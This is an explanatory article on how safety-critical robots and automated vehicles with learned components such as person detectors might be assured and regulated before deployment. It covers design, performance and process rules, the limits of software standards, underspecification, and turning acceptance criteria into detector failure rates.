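# Can machine-learning components in safety-critical robots be shown safe before deployment?

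## What is a learned component, and how do safety rules usually work?

A learned component is a part of a robot's software, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer, as in conventional software. Self-driving cars use learned components to detect pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights, and factory arms, delivery robots, drones and surgical machines use them for similar jobs. Many of these machines are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure people, damage the environment or have other catastrophic results. Someone therefore has to decide whether such a machine will be safe enough before it goes into use. The evidence and reasoning behind that decision make up the machine's pre-deployment assurance.

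Learned components are attractive because they are flexible. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, designers want them chiefly for "open worlds", places that nobody has fully mapped or modelled. A caged factory arm that repeats one weld can do without them, but a machine that must notice a person in a busy aisle is harder to build that way, because nobody has managed to define what a person looks like in terms of pixels.

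### A warehouse robot that stops for people

One example is a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse where people also work. It drives at 2 metres per second, the pace of a slow jog, and a person gets in its way about ten times per hour of driving. A camera on the front takes ten images a second. For each image, a neural network called the person detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly that part of the image resembles a person. If a box in the robot's path scores above a threshold, say 0.5, a few lines of ordinary code apply the brakes. The brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops one metre after they engage. Each image in which the detector misses the person delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which the robot travels another 20 centimetres.

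Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. Here, the hazard is a heavy machine moving among people. A safety function is something the machine does to keep a hazard from causing harm, and this robot's safety function is to stop for people. That function depends on a chain of camera, detector, code and brakes, of which only the detector is learned. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the robot is meant to work, such as a flat dry floor, normal lighting, and adults on foot or pushing trolleys. In driving, the usual term is operational design domain, or ODD. Whether the domain includes a picker kneeling behind a pallet depends on how carefully the maker described it.

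The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context, so a safe system can still carry some risk. Tolerable risk changes over time and with how a system is used. The Wright brothers accepted far more danger than airline passengers do now, and a military aircraft may have a different tolerable risk from the same aircraft in commercial service.

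### How the detector gets its behaviour

Engineers train a person detector by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. They collect perhaps a hundred thousand warehouse images, and people draw a box, called a label, around every person in each image. The network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These typically start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless.

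Training then repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The network processes a batch of images, and a formula called the loss function compares its output with the labels. The formula combines the errors (missed people, boxes around things that are not people, boxes in the wrong place) into a single number, the loss. The training algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, then shifts all of them a little in the direction that would. Over many cycles the loss falls. It rarely reaches zero, as the National Academies point out, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct output on new ones.

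The engineers choose the images, the labels, the loss function and the general shape of the network. The parameters follow from those choices, without anyone specifying what a person looks like.

A network can do well on the images it was trained on and badly on others, so engineers divide their images into three sets. They use the training data to adjust the network's parameters. They use the validation data to choose between versions, such as a larger or smaller network, a longer or shorter training run, or a threshold of 0.5 or 0.3. They use the test data only after making these choices, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on images that played no part in training or selection.

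Engineers need a separate test set because picking the version that does best on the validation images tends to make its miss rate look too low, even though those images are also new to the network's parameters. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 2%. On validation images showing 1,000 people, each version should miss about 20, but chance will typically shift the count by four or five either way. If the versions err independently, the best of the twenty will miss only about 12. The team picks that version and measures a miss rate of 1.2%, though its true rate is still 2%. A fresh test set removes this bias, provided the team uses it only once. If the engineers adjust the detector after seeing the test result and then test again on the same images, they are using those images as validation data.

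Machine-learning engineers call the tuning step just described "validation", but safety engineers use the word for showing that a finished system is fit for its intended use in the place where it will work. They do this near the end of a project, alongside verification, which checks that the system meets its written specification. If a developer reports that "the detector has been validated", a safety assessor could reasonably conclude that the robot is ready to run among people, when the developer may mean only that somebody picked a good threshold. The National Academies found minimal interaction between the two communities, and presented the need to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures as the most important finding of the study.

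### Three ways to write a safety rule

Safety law for machines is much older than learned components, and most of its rules take one of three forms. A design mandate specifies how a product must be built, for example with a red emergency-stop button on each side of a robot. A performance standard specifies what the product must achieve in a stated test but leaves the design free. It might require a fully loaded robot moving at 2 metres per second on dry concrete to stop within 1.5 metres. A process standard specifies how the maker must work, without fixing the design or the result. For example, the company must list the hazards, assign someone to each, record what was done about them and let an inspector see the records.

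Legal scholars have studied when each form works. Much of this work comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who calls the three forms technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. It concludes that management-based rules can be effective where the regulated firms differ greatly and where the regulator has difficulty monitoring the results.

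Those two conditions also indicate what the other forms of rule need. A design mandate needs makers similar enough for one design to suit them all, and a regulator who knows which design is safe. Its great advantage is that an inspector can then enforce it at a glance. A performance standard can work for very different makers, but it needs a result that someone can measure. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warned that such rules can work poorly, and even create new problems, when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor the performance they want. He objected to people treating these rules as a cure-all based on intuition, but he did not argue for abandoning them.

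Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that process standards leave it unclear what counts as "good management". The regulator also has to intervene at several stages of production, which involves public officials far more closely with private firms than other kinds of regulation do. And a company could keep perfect records of its training process and still produce a poor detector.

More recently, Coglianese has applied the scheme to artificial intelligence. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) calls fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and proposes a management-based approach instead, a "leash" of flexible oversight that moves with the technology. One reason, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's summary, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for prescriptive rules. This argument is weaker for a single kind of machine with a single safety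 function, such as stopping for people, than for AI as a whole, because a regulator can at least say what the machine should achieve. For the warehouse robot, the condition about measurement is harder to meet. A design mandate for the detector's internals is unlikely to work in any case, since nobody can say which parameter values are safe.

### The brake pedal

A 2026 change to American car rules shows how a design mandate differs from a performance standard. The US federal rule on car brakes, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, contains both. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a foot control for the main brakes and letters at least 3.2 millimetres high in the warning on the brake-fluid reservoir. Both of these are design mandates. It also requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70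 metres, which is a performance standard.

The stopping test is precise about its conditions. The air temperature must lie between 0 and 40 °C, the wind must not exceed 5 metres per second, and the road must have a stated friction. The car makes six stops and passes if at least one of them is short enough. For cars that cannot reach 100 km/h the eCFR text gives a formula:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here S is the stopping distance in metres and V is the speed in km/h. The limit is 70 metres at 100 km/h and 20 metres at 50 km/h. The formula allows a little over a third of a second for the brakes to take hold, followed by a steady deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared. The physics of braking is simple enough that one short equation covers a range of speeds, and engineers can infer a good deal about other stops from a few on a test track. They have no comparable equation for predicting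 from a detector's success on one image whether it will succeed on the next.

In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that writes these standards, proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keeping the required stopping distances for all vehicles. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, that NHTSA was "tearing down pointless barriers to innovative designs" while strengthening the safety requirements that matter. In an interview that appeared in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he said the aim was to keep the same performance requirements and remove "the design-restricting elements".

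A pedal within a passenger's reach could also be a safety hazard in a driverless car. The law firm Crowell noted in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that someone might press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving system.

The proposal keeps some design mandates. Parking brakes would no longer have to be the friction type, but they would still have to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, since an electric brake might release when the power fails. Forbidding a design is sensible here because the regulator knows exactly which design it is worried about and why.

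The surviving performance standard covers only what happens after the decision to brake. Under the present rule, testers measure stopping distance from the point where force reaches the brake control. For cars without a pedal, Crowell explains, they would measure from the point where the driving system transmits its electronic braking command. A human driver used to decide when to brake, and the law dealt with drivers separately, through licences and traffic rules. In a driverless car the decision depends on learned components, and at 100 km/h each second of delay in recognising a pedestrian adds 28 metres that the test does not measure. The law firm Sidley Austin reports in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the agency acknowledges the amended rule would leave open whether a car brakes when it should in a particular traffic situation. NHTSA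 is working separately on tests of driving competence. Similarly, the warehouse robot could pass a 1.5-metre stopping test every time even if its detector never recognised anybody.

The agency took comments on the pedal proposal until August 26, 2026. Manufacturers must meet the old requirement until a final rule takes effect, but they can apply for exemptions. ABC News reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received approval in July 2026 to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years.

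The pedal rule is one of many that assume a human driver. In a project that began in 2017, NHTSA reviewed 81 federal vehicle standards to see how they would apply to cars with automated driving systems, and it published the results in four volumes. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) summarizes the project and traces the problem to this assumption. Some rules mention a driver explicitly. Others base a test procedure on something a human does, as the brake test does when it limits the force on the pedal to 500 newtons. One standard puts the tyre information label on the "driver's side", so NHTSA has proposed using the left side in vehicles without a driver's side. Although the Safety Act of 1966, which created the agency, called for performance requirements rather than design requirements, NHTSA says it sometimes writes unintended barriers into its standards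 because it cannot always foresee new technology.

### Who checks that a product meets the rule

Someone must also decide whether a product complies with a rule, and countries do this differently. Under type approval, which the European Union uses for cars, the maker must obtain an authority's approval before selling a new type of vehicle. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles, a designated technical service tests the vehicles, and the authority grants or refuses approval. The maker must then show that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type.

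The United States uses self-certification for cars. The manufacturer declares that each vehicle meets every applicable federal standard and sells it without NHTSA's prior approval. The agency later buys vehicles and tests them, and it can order a recall. It can also act against a safety defect in a vehicle that meets every standard, and Sidley notes that many investigations and recalls arise this way. At present, NHTSA relies mainly on this power to act after the fact to regulate how driverless cars behave. When Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 because they had driven through construction zones at speed, there was no federal performance standard for automated driving that the vehicles could have failed beforehand.

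The choice of regime affects which standards are usable. An approval authority can ask questions, demand more tests and exercise judgement, if it employs people who understand the technology. A manufacturer that certifies its own product needs a rule it can apply without anyone else's judgement. Morrison put this requirement strictly, telling Claims Journal that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A rule that a vehicle must stop within seventy metres from 100 km/h meets that requirement, but "The robot shall reliably recognise people" doesn't meet it unless someone specifies which people, in what conditions, and how often the robot may fail.

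## Why can't a rule prescribe how a learned component is built?

If nobody can yet say how often a person detector may fail, a regulator might try to control how its maker builds it. Regulators have long done this with ordinary software. The main standards are ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, including those in factories, and DO-178C for aircraft. They mostly govern the development process, but they also place substantial limits on the design. For example, Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, discourages several programming habits that make a program's behaviour hard to predict. All three require more work where a failure would do more harm.

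### How engineers assure ordinary software

The warehouse robot's braking code is a small example of the method. Suppose the engineers require the software to command full braking within 50 milliseconds when the detector reports a person in the path with a score above 0.5. They number the requirement and record which lines of code implement it and which tests check it. Engineers call this traceability, and it lets an assessor find the code that implements a requirement or the requirement behind a line of code. A line with no requirement needs an explanation. A second engineer also reviews the code by reading it.

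The tests must then exercise the code thoroughly, which engineers measure as coverage. The braking code has two conditions, one on the box's position and one on its score. Branch coverage needs only two tests, one in which the code brakes and one in which it does not. The strictest level of DO-178C, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests show that here: a high-scoring box in the path, a low-scoring box in the path, and a high-scoring box off to the side. If the programmer had forgotten to check the box's position, the third test would fail, though passing all three would not prove the code right.

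*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this checking into three tasks. "Intent" means showing that the specification, the detailed account of what the software will do, is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. "Correctness" means showing that the program matches the specification. "Innocuity" means showing that anything in the program that does not come from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. For instance, a program that needs only a few trigonometric functions may include a whole mathematical library.

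### What breaks when the software is a network

The check on intent fails first. An engineer can write "detect people in the path" as a requirement, but nobody can turn it into a complete specification. A picker may be kneeling, carrying a box that hides the upper body, or visible only as a pair of legs below a shelf. A life-size cardboard figure is not a person, though it looks more like one than the legs do. In practice, the labelled training images replace the specification, but they give the right answer only for the hundred thousand cases they contain.

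Traceability fails too. If parameter number 4,817,203 of the detector has the value 0.0131, that value can't be traced to any requirement, and the parameter may affect the output for images of both people and pallets. A reviewer can read the whole parameter file without learning whether the detector recognises someone kneeling. Innocuity is just as hard to check. If most people in the training images wore orange vests, the detector may depend on the vests, and no line in the file identifies that dependence as unintended.

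High code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network, and an assessor can learn almost nothing from it. The program that runs the network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so the team could reach close to 100% coverage by testing it on one photograph of an empty aisle.

Researchers have looked for a measure better suited to networks. In *DeepXplore*, Kexin Pei and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that increasing coverage led to test sets that exposed fewer defects and contained less natural-looking images. Testing every combination of units is infeasible, since even a small network with 1,000 units that are each on or off has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

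Finally, the same design can behave in different ways. If the engineers retrain the detector on images from another warehouse, its behaviour changes even though the code is the same. An inspector who approved the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the network's units, would have approved both versions.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki judged whether each of the 34 methods that Part 6 of the standard lists for individual units of software could apply to a learned component. About 40% could not, and the rest applied directly or after some adaptation. They found that many of the methods assumed conventional, step-by-step programming, and they suggested that the standard state the purpose of a technique instead of its details.

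The 40% figure counts methods and does not measure lost safety. Some of the methods that no longer apply concern coding style, and a learned component loses little without them. Losing the specification matters much more because other methods depend on it. For example, a tester without a specification can't say in general what the right output is.

Standards bodies have since published documents for learned components, including ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles. In April 2026, a United Nations working group on AI in vehicles drew on it for a catalogue of 23 risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules, these include black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The catalogue lists standards and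 frameworks that might help manage each risk, but it does not prescribe a network design that would remove the risk.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

A regulator could prescribe the training images, the loss function and the training program as well as the architecture. An experiment at Google shows why even this would not determine how the trained component behaves.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller, Dan Moldovan and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on the same images with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number from which the computer generates the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard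 deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the same networks heavily pixelated images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose roughly twentyfold to 2.4 points. They repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first learned from far more images. These copies did better overall, but their accuracy also varied more when the images were altered. They averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The researchers called this underspecification, meaning that the training recipe and the ordinary test leave many different networks equally acceptable, and those networks perform differently when conditions change.

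Changing the brightness did not have this effect; the first network's standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Extreme pixelation is also unlikely in a warehouse. But the researchers found the same kind of divergence in networks that screen eye scans for disease, when the scans came from a type of camera absent from the training data. It is ordinary for a robot to be fitted with a new camera.

A rule that fixed the whole recipe would therefore have admitted all 50 networks, including the worse ones. The regulator could also fix the seed, which in principle would determine a single network. But someone would first have to test the candidates to choose the seed, so the safety evidence would come from those tests.

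### Why understanding the design matters

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when hazards are serious, testing a finished component such as the detector is not enough on its own to show that it is safe. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Airliners must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, and testing one system for that long would take around 115,000 years.

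Aviation engineers avoid this problem by examining how the system works and how they built it until they are confident that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby express that confidence as a probability. If assessors are 95% confident that the system has no faults, a statistical method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about ten times as many further hours without failure as they have already seen in testing.

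A fleet of fifty warehouse robots that each drive 2,000 hours a year would drive 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence in the design, 10,000 hours of testing without failure would support a claim about that whole year, and the first year's record could then support a claim about the next. Without that prior confidence, the same testing would give even odds of the fleet getting through its first five weeks without a failure.

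A learned component does not supply that prior confidence. Its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment, and its inner workings are too opaque for anyone to argue that it is free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that makers cannot at present rely on avoiding faults in learned components. They propose accepting that these components will fail and surrounding them with simpler parts that engineers can assure in the usual way. Safety engineers already treat bought-in software of unknown origin this way. The approach is harder to apply to perception, because a part that checks whether the robot is about to hit someone must also locate people.

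The argument is limited because the 95% is a judgement, and experts can be wrong about a design they believe they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves point out that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified, and their examples include the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software. The argument also weakens as the target becomes less demanding. For modest risks, they accept that statistical testing and operating experience can be combined with a modest amount of analysis.

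Neural networks may not always be opaque. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to concepts, but judged it still some way short of what assurance needs. If assessors could work out from a detector's parameters how it recognizes a kneeling person and where that method stops working, they would have some of the missing evidence, and a rule could refer to specific mechanisms inside the detector.

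### Design rules that do work

Some design rules remain useful even though none of them determines what the network has learned. The clearest example is a rule that the network must not change once it is in use. The UN's first global rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, come close to this. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a post from the law firm Bennett Jones, summarises them. Its heading refers to a "prohibition" on self-modifying AI, but the text below says the framework "assumes" that the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change how it drives. The difference matters because a manufacturer whose vehicle did learn in this way would breach a prohibition, but if the framework only assumes otherwise, the vehicle would simply fall outside what the drafters had in mind.

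If the maker freezes the network's parameters after testing, the test evidence still applies to the network in each vehicle. An inspector can check that a vehicle has the approved version by comparing digital fingerprints of the parameters, which is nearly as simple as looking for a brake pedal. But a frozen detector that misses kneeling people will keep missing them until the maker retrains it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a document on AI in regulated vehicle systems treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before the maker installs it through a controlled software update.

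That is slow if a company retrains every few weeks. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that makers run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would regulate AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements, and would avoid re-approval of model updates. Such a process standard would make the authority rely more on the company's own checks of each new version.

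A rule can also require particular sensors. For the warehouse robot, it might require a laser scanner that stops the machine for any object within 1.5 metres. An inspector can check that the scanner is installed and test it with a cardboard box. The scanner doesn't need a definition of a person, but the robot will also stop for stray cartons. How much safety the scanner adds depends on how often it and the detector fail at the same time.

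Extra sensors help less when learned components still have to interpret what they record. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the radar system classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar system then classified her as "other", alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, and later alternated between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was going. This car would have met a rule requiring three kinds of sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby add that Uber's method of combining the sensors was particularly poor and that better ones are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

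The remaining option is a rule about training data, such as a minimum number of images of people kneeling. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a list of documents submitted to the UN's vehicle-rules forum, includes a September 2025 proposal for guidance on assessing datasets for automated driving. A data rule can fill a gap that somebody has already noticed, and an inspector can check compliance by counting the images. But the rule cannot guarantee what a network will learn from them, as the fifty networks trained on identical data showed. The labels may also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby, who note that developers often have another AI system label the training images because there are so many, do not regard such data as high quality.

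### When one network does the whole job

All of these rules depend on an inspector being able to tell the learned component apart from the rest of the machine. In an end-to-end system, a single learned model goes from sensor input to action, with no separately specified stages between. An end-to-end warehouse robot would turn camera images directly into commands for its wheels and brakes. It would have no box around the person, no score to compare with 0.5 and no braking code to review, so the three coverage tests could not be applied. In 2017, Salay and his co-authors advised against building safety-critical functions this way.

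Carmakers still have reasons to use end-to-end driving systems. In early October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on them to the UN working group on automated driving, then meeting in Sydney. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, according to the paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. The paper also sets out three concerns about their black-box nature.

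One of Japan's concerns is that it is hard to see how the system reaches a decision. If the end-to-end robot drives into a picker, an investigator may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and chose the wrong action. With the original robot, the investigator could find out from a log of the detector's boxes. Not being able to see how the system decides also makes it harder to find the root cause of an accident, which is another of Japan's concerns. An engineer who can't locate the fault has trouble showing that a new version has removed it.

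Japan is also concerned about reproducibility. A brake test is useful partly because another laboratory can repeat it and get nearly the same result. If small differences in light or in the position of other vehicles can change an end-to-end system's response, repeating a track test may give a different result, so one pass is weaker evidence that the system will pass again.

In its paper, Japan asks the group to identify the key issues with end-to-end driving, then discuss and organise them, including whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider specific amendments to the rules. Japan proposed no technical requirement. The group had already listed end-to-end AI as a topic for a second phase of work, with a first meeting scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague.

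According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the terms of reference proposed for that phase call for performance-based, technology-neutral draft amendments by January 2029. A requirement that applied only to end-to-end systems would be hard to reconcile with technology neutrality. The group could avoid the conflict by requiring the same result of every automated vehicle, for example that investigators can establish after a crash why it did not brake. Makers of end-to-end systems would then have to find a way to provide that explanation or add separate stages that do.

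## What level of safety should be required, and what does it demand of the component?

A rule that does not prescribe a design must instead set how good the result has to be. Safety engineers call this level the acceptance criterion. It can be a number, such as one dangerous failure per million hours, or a comparison, such as "as safe as a careful driver". Makers of machinery and aircraft mostly use failure rates. For cars, the debate is mainly about two comparisons with human drivers and the phrase "unreasonable risk".

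### Failures per hour

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that operate continuously into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter. ISO 13849, which covers machine control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the same as integrity level 2.

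In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how severe the failure would be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a limit of one per thousand flight hours for a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload. The limit of one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures is a million times stricter.

Engineers can divide a failure rate among the parts of a machine, but they can't divide a comparison. However, they devised these rates for hardware that breaks at random, such as a valve that sticks. Pai explains that in conventional aircraft systems, engineers apply the rates only to hardware, and for software they set a required level of rigour in development. A detector can miss a kneeling picker without any hardware fault, and it would miss the same image again.

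Pai's solution is to treat every wrong output as a failure and to ask how often the inputs that cause it turn up:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, so the failure rate depends on both the detector and the warehouse. If the detector always misses kneeling people, and the robot moves to a site where people kneel a hundred times as often, those failures become a hundred times as frequent even though the detector's parameters are the same.

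An hourly rate is also an average, so it can hide who bears the risk. A robot could meet its target even if nearly all its failures affected the few workers who restock the bottom shelves.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" but set no fixed performance figures. Britain's Department for Transport proposes nearly the same wording in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles ministers will use to authorise self-driving vehicles. The department argues that this is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

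The phrase comes from the law on human drivers. A court can apply it without a number because the court judges one piece of driving after the event, for example by asking whether a careful driver would have overtaken there. An authority approving a car in advance has to judge how it will behave on millions of future occasions.

Nobody has settled how to do that. In February 2026 the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA that the UN benchmark does not define a baseline or specify how a maker would demonstrate equivalence. On the same day Consumer Reports (2026) told the agency that the comparison was insufficient without objective criteria. The carmakers wanted to replace the comparison with metrics based on particular scenarios, while Consumer Reports accepted the comparison as a general concept and wanted independent assessment of makers' safety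 claims.

According to the British consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, takes this driver to be someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft from the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-rules forum, would let manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, without presuming any one approach to be better. Two manufacturers could then both meet the benchmark by comparing their cars with different drivers.

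Britain's draft describes behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no numerical target. The Department for Transport reasons that early deployments will be too small to show whether a target has been met, and that collision figures become available only after authorisation. It expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers.

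That inference is more reliable for people than for networks. A driving examiner who watches a learner stop for a standing pedestrian can assume that the learner would also recognise a kneeling one, because human eyesight works that way. The examiner cannot assume this of a learned component, so a car could make no mistakes in a long test and still fail to recognise something that any licensed driver would.

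### Fewer injuries than the average driver

A less demanding standard is that automated vehicles be "overall, safer than the average human driver". This was one of three possible standards that the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland included in their review of the law. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

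This criterion is attractive because it is based on injuries. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. There is also a moral case for accepting a modest improvement. If cars slightly better than the average driver are ready now, waiting for much better ones allows injuries that the first cars would have prevented.

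The result depends on which average the maker chooses, because crash rates differ between kinds of road and police records omit some collisions. Under Britain's draft, any data on human drivers should therefore come from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also sufficiently represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers, which moves the comparison back towards the careful driver.

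Some people can face more risk even when the average risk falls. Suppose a careful driver has half as many crashes per mile as the average driver, and an automated car has 30% fewer than average. A passenger who switches from the careful driver to the car faces a 40% higher risk of a crash per mile.

A shift in risk between groups of road users is harder to notice. If human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars doing the same driving would injure 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians, total injuries fall by 30% while injuries to pedestrians double. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons could mask important differences. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, so its figures do not show such a shift, but the criterion would permit one. Britain's draft principles include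 a separate instruction to makers to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

### No unreasonable risk

The carmakers' association prefers a standard of "unreasonable risk", which is already part of the American legal definition of motor vehicle safety. It objects to a clause in the UN text under which automated driving "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system can rule out a blocked sensor or stop instantly. The "unreasonable risk" standard allows for crashes that a properly working car could not avoid.

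It also does not specify how much risk is permitted. Consumer Reports points out that findings of unreasonable risk in the US arise mainly when NHTSA uses its powers over defects and non-compliance. A maker deciding whether to release a car has no crashes to examine yet and no threshold to compare them with.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first published, defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition is another comparison with human driving, and because it refers to overall risk, a maker could argue that a large safety gain for occupants outweighs a smaller loss for pedestrians.

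Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, note that the regulation defines "unreasonable" but not "risk". They want explicit definitions because regulators and engineers can agree that cars must be safe while meaning different things by "safe". A lawyer who takes the word to mean free of all risk will reject a car that an engineer considers safe enough. The engineer also has to weigh safety against mobility, because a car that brakes for every shadow is of little use.

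### From the robot's target to the detector's

Verbal criteria such as "careful" or "reasonable" do not give the team building a person detector a figure to work to. Someone has to turn them into a rate, then work out what the network must do to meet it.

For the warehouse robot, suppose the target is at most one dangerous failure per million hours of driving. People get in the robot's way about ten times an hour on average, but the target should also hold at the busiest sites, so the engineers assume 20. A million hours then contain 20 million encounters, and only one of them may end in a dangerous failure:

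1 ÷ 20,000,000 = 5 in 100 million per encounter

This allowance covers the whole chain of camera, detector, code and brakes. Engineers usually divide it with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole. In a simple chain, the failure of any part makes the whole chain fail, so the chain's failure probability is roughly the sum of its parts', and a larger share for the brakes leaves less for the detector. For simplicity, we assume that the other parts never fail and the detector gets the full allowance.

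The engineers must also decide what counts as a failure. A picker might step out 1.5 metres ahead of the robot, which needs one metre to stop and covers 20 centimetres between images. If the detector misses the first two images and catches the third, the robot stops with 10 centimetres to spare. If it misses the first three, the robot hits the picker at about 0.6 metres per second. Most encounters allow more room, but the engineers cautiously treat them all like this one, so they count three misses in a row as a dangerous failure.

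Now suppose the detector misses a person in one image out of 1,000, which is twenty times better than the 2% miss rate used earlier. If the three images are independent, meaning that a miss in one says nothing about the next, the probability of missing all three is:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a billion

That is fifty times better than the target requires. The detector that misses 2% of images would miss all three in 8 of every million encounters, which is 160 times as often as the target allows.

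### Misses that persist

The images are not independent, because they are taken a tenth of a second apart and show almost the same scene. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a picker whose upper body is hidden by a box, it will probably miss the picker in the next image too.

The way networks learn makes such runs of misses more likely. The National Academies explain that machine-learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones. A detector that depends on orange vests could miss a picker without one for as long as that picker stayed in view.

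Suppose that in a tenth of cases where the detector misses the first image, the cause persists and it misses the next two as well. The tenth is an assumption, chosen to show how much depends on it. The probability of a dangerous failure is now at least:

0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

This is 2,000 times the allowed rate. At 20 encounters an hour, one robot would fail dangerously about every 500 hours. A fleet of fifty, driving a total of 100,000 hours a year, would have about 200 such failures a year, while the target allows one every ten years.

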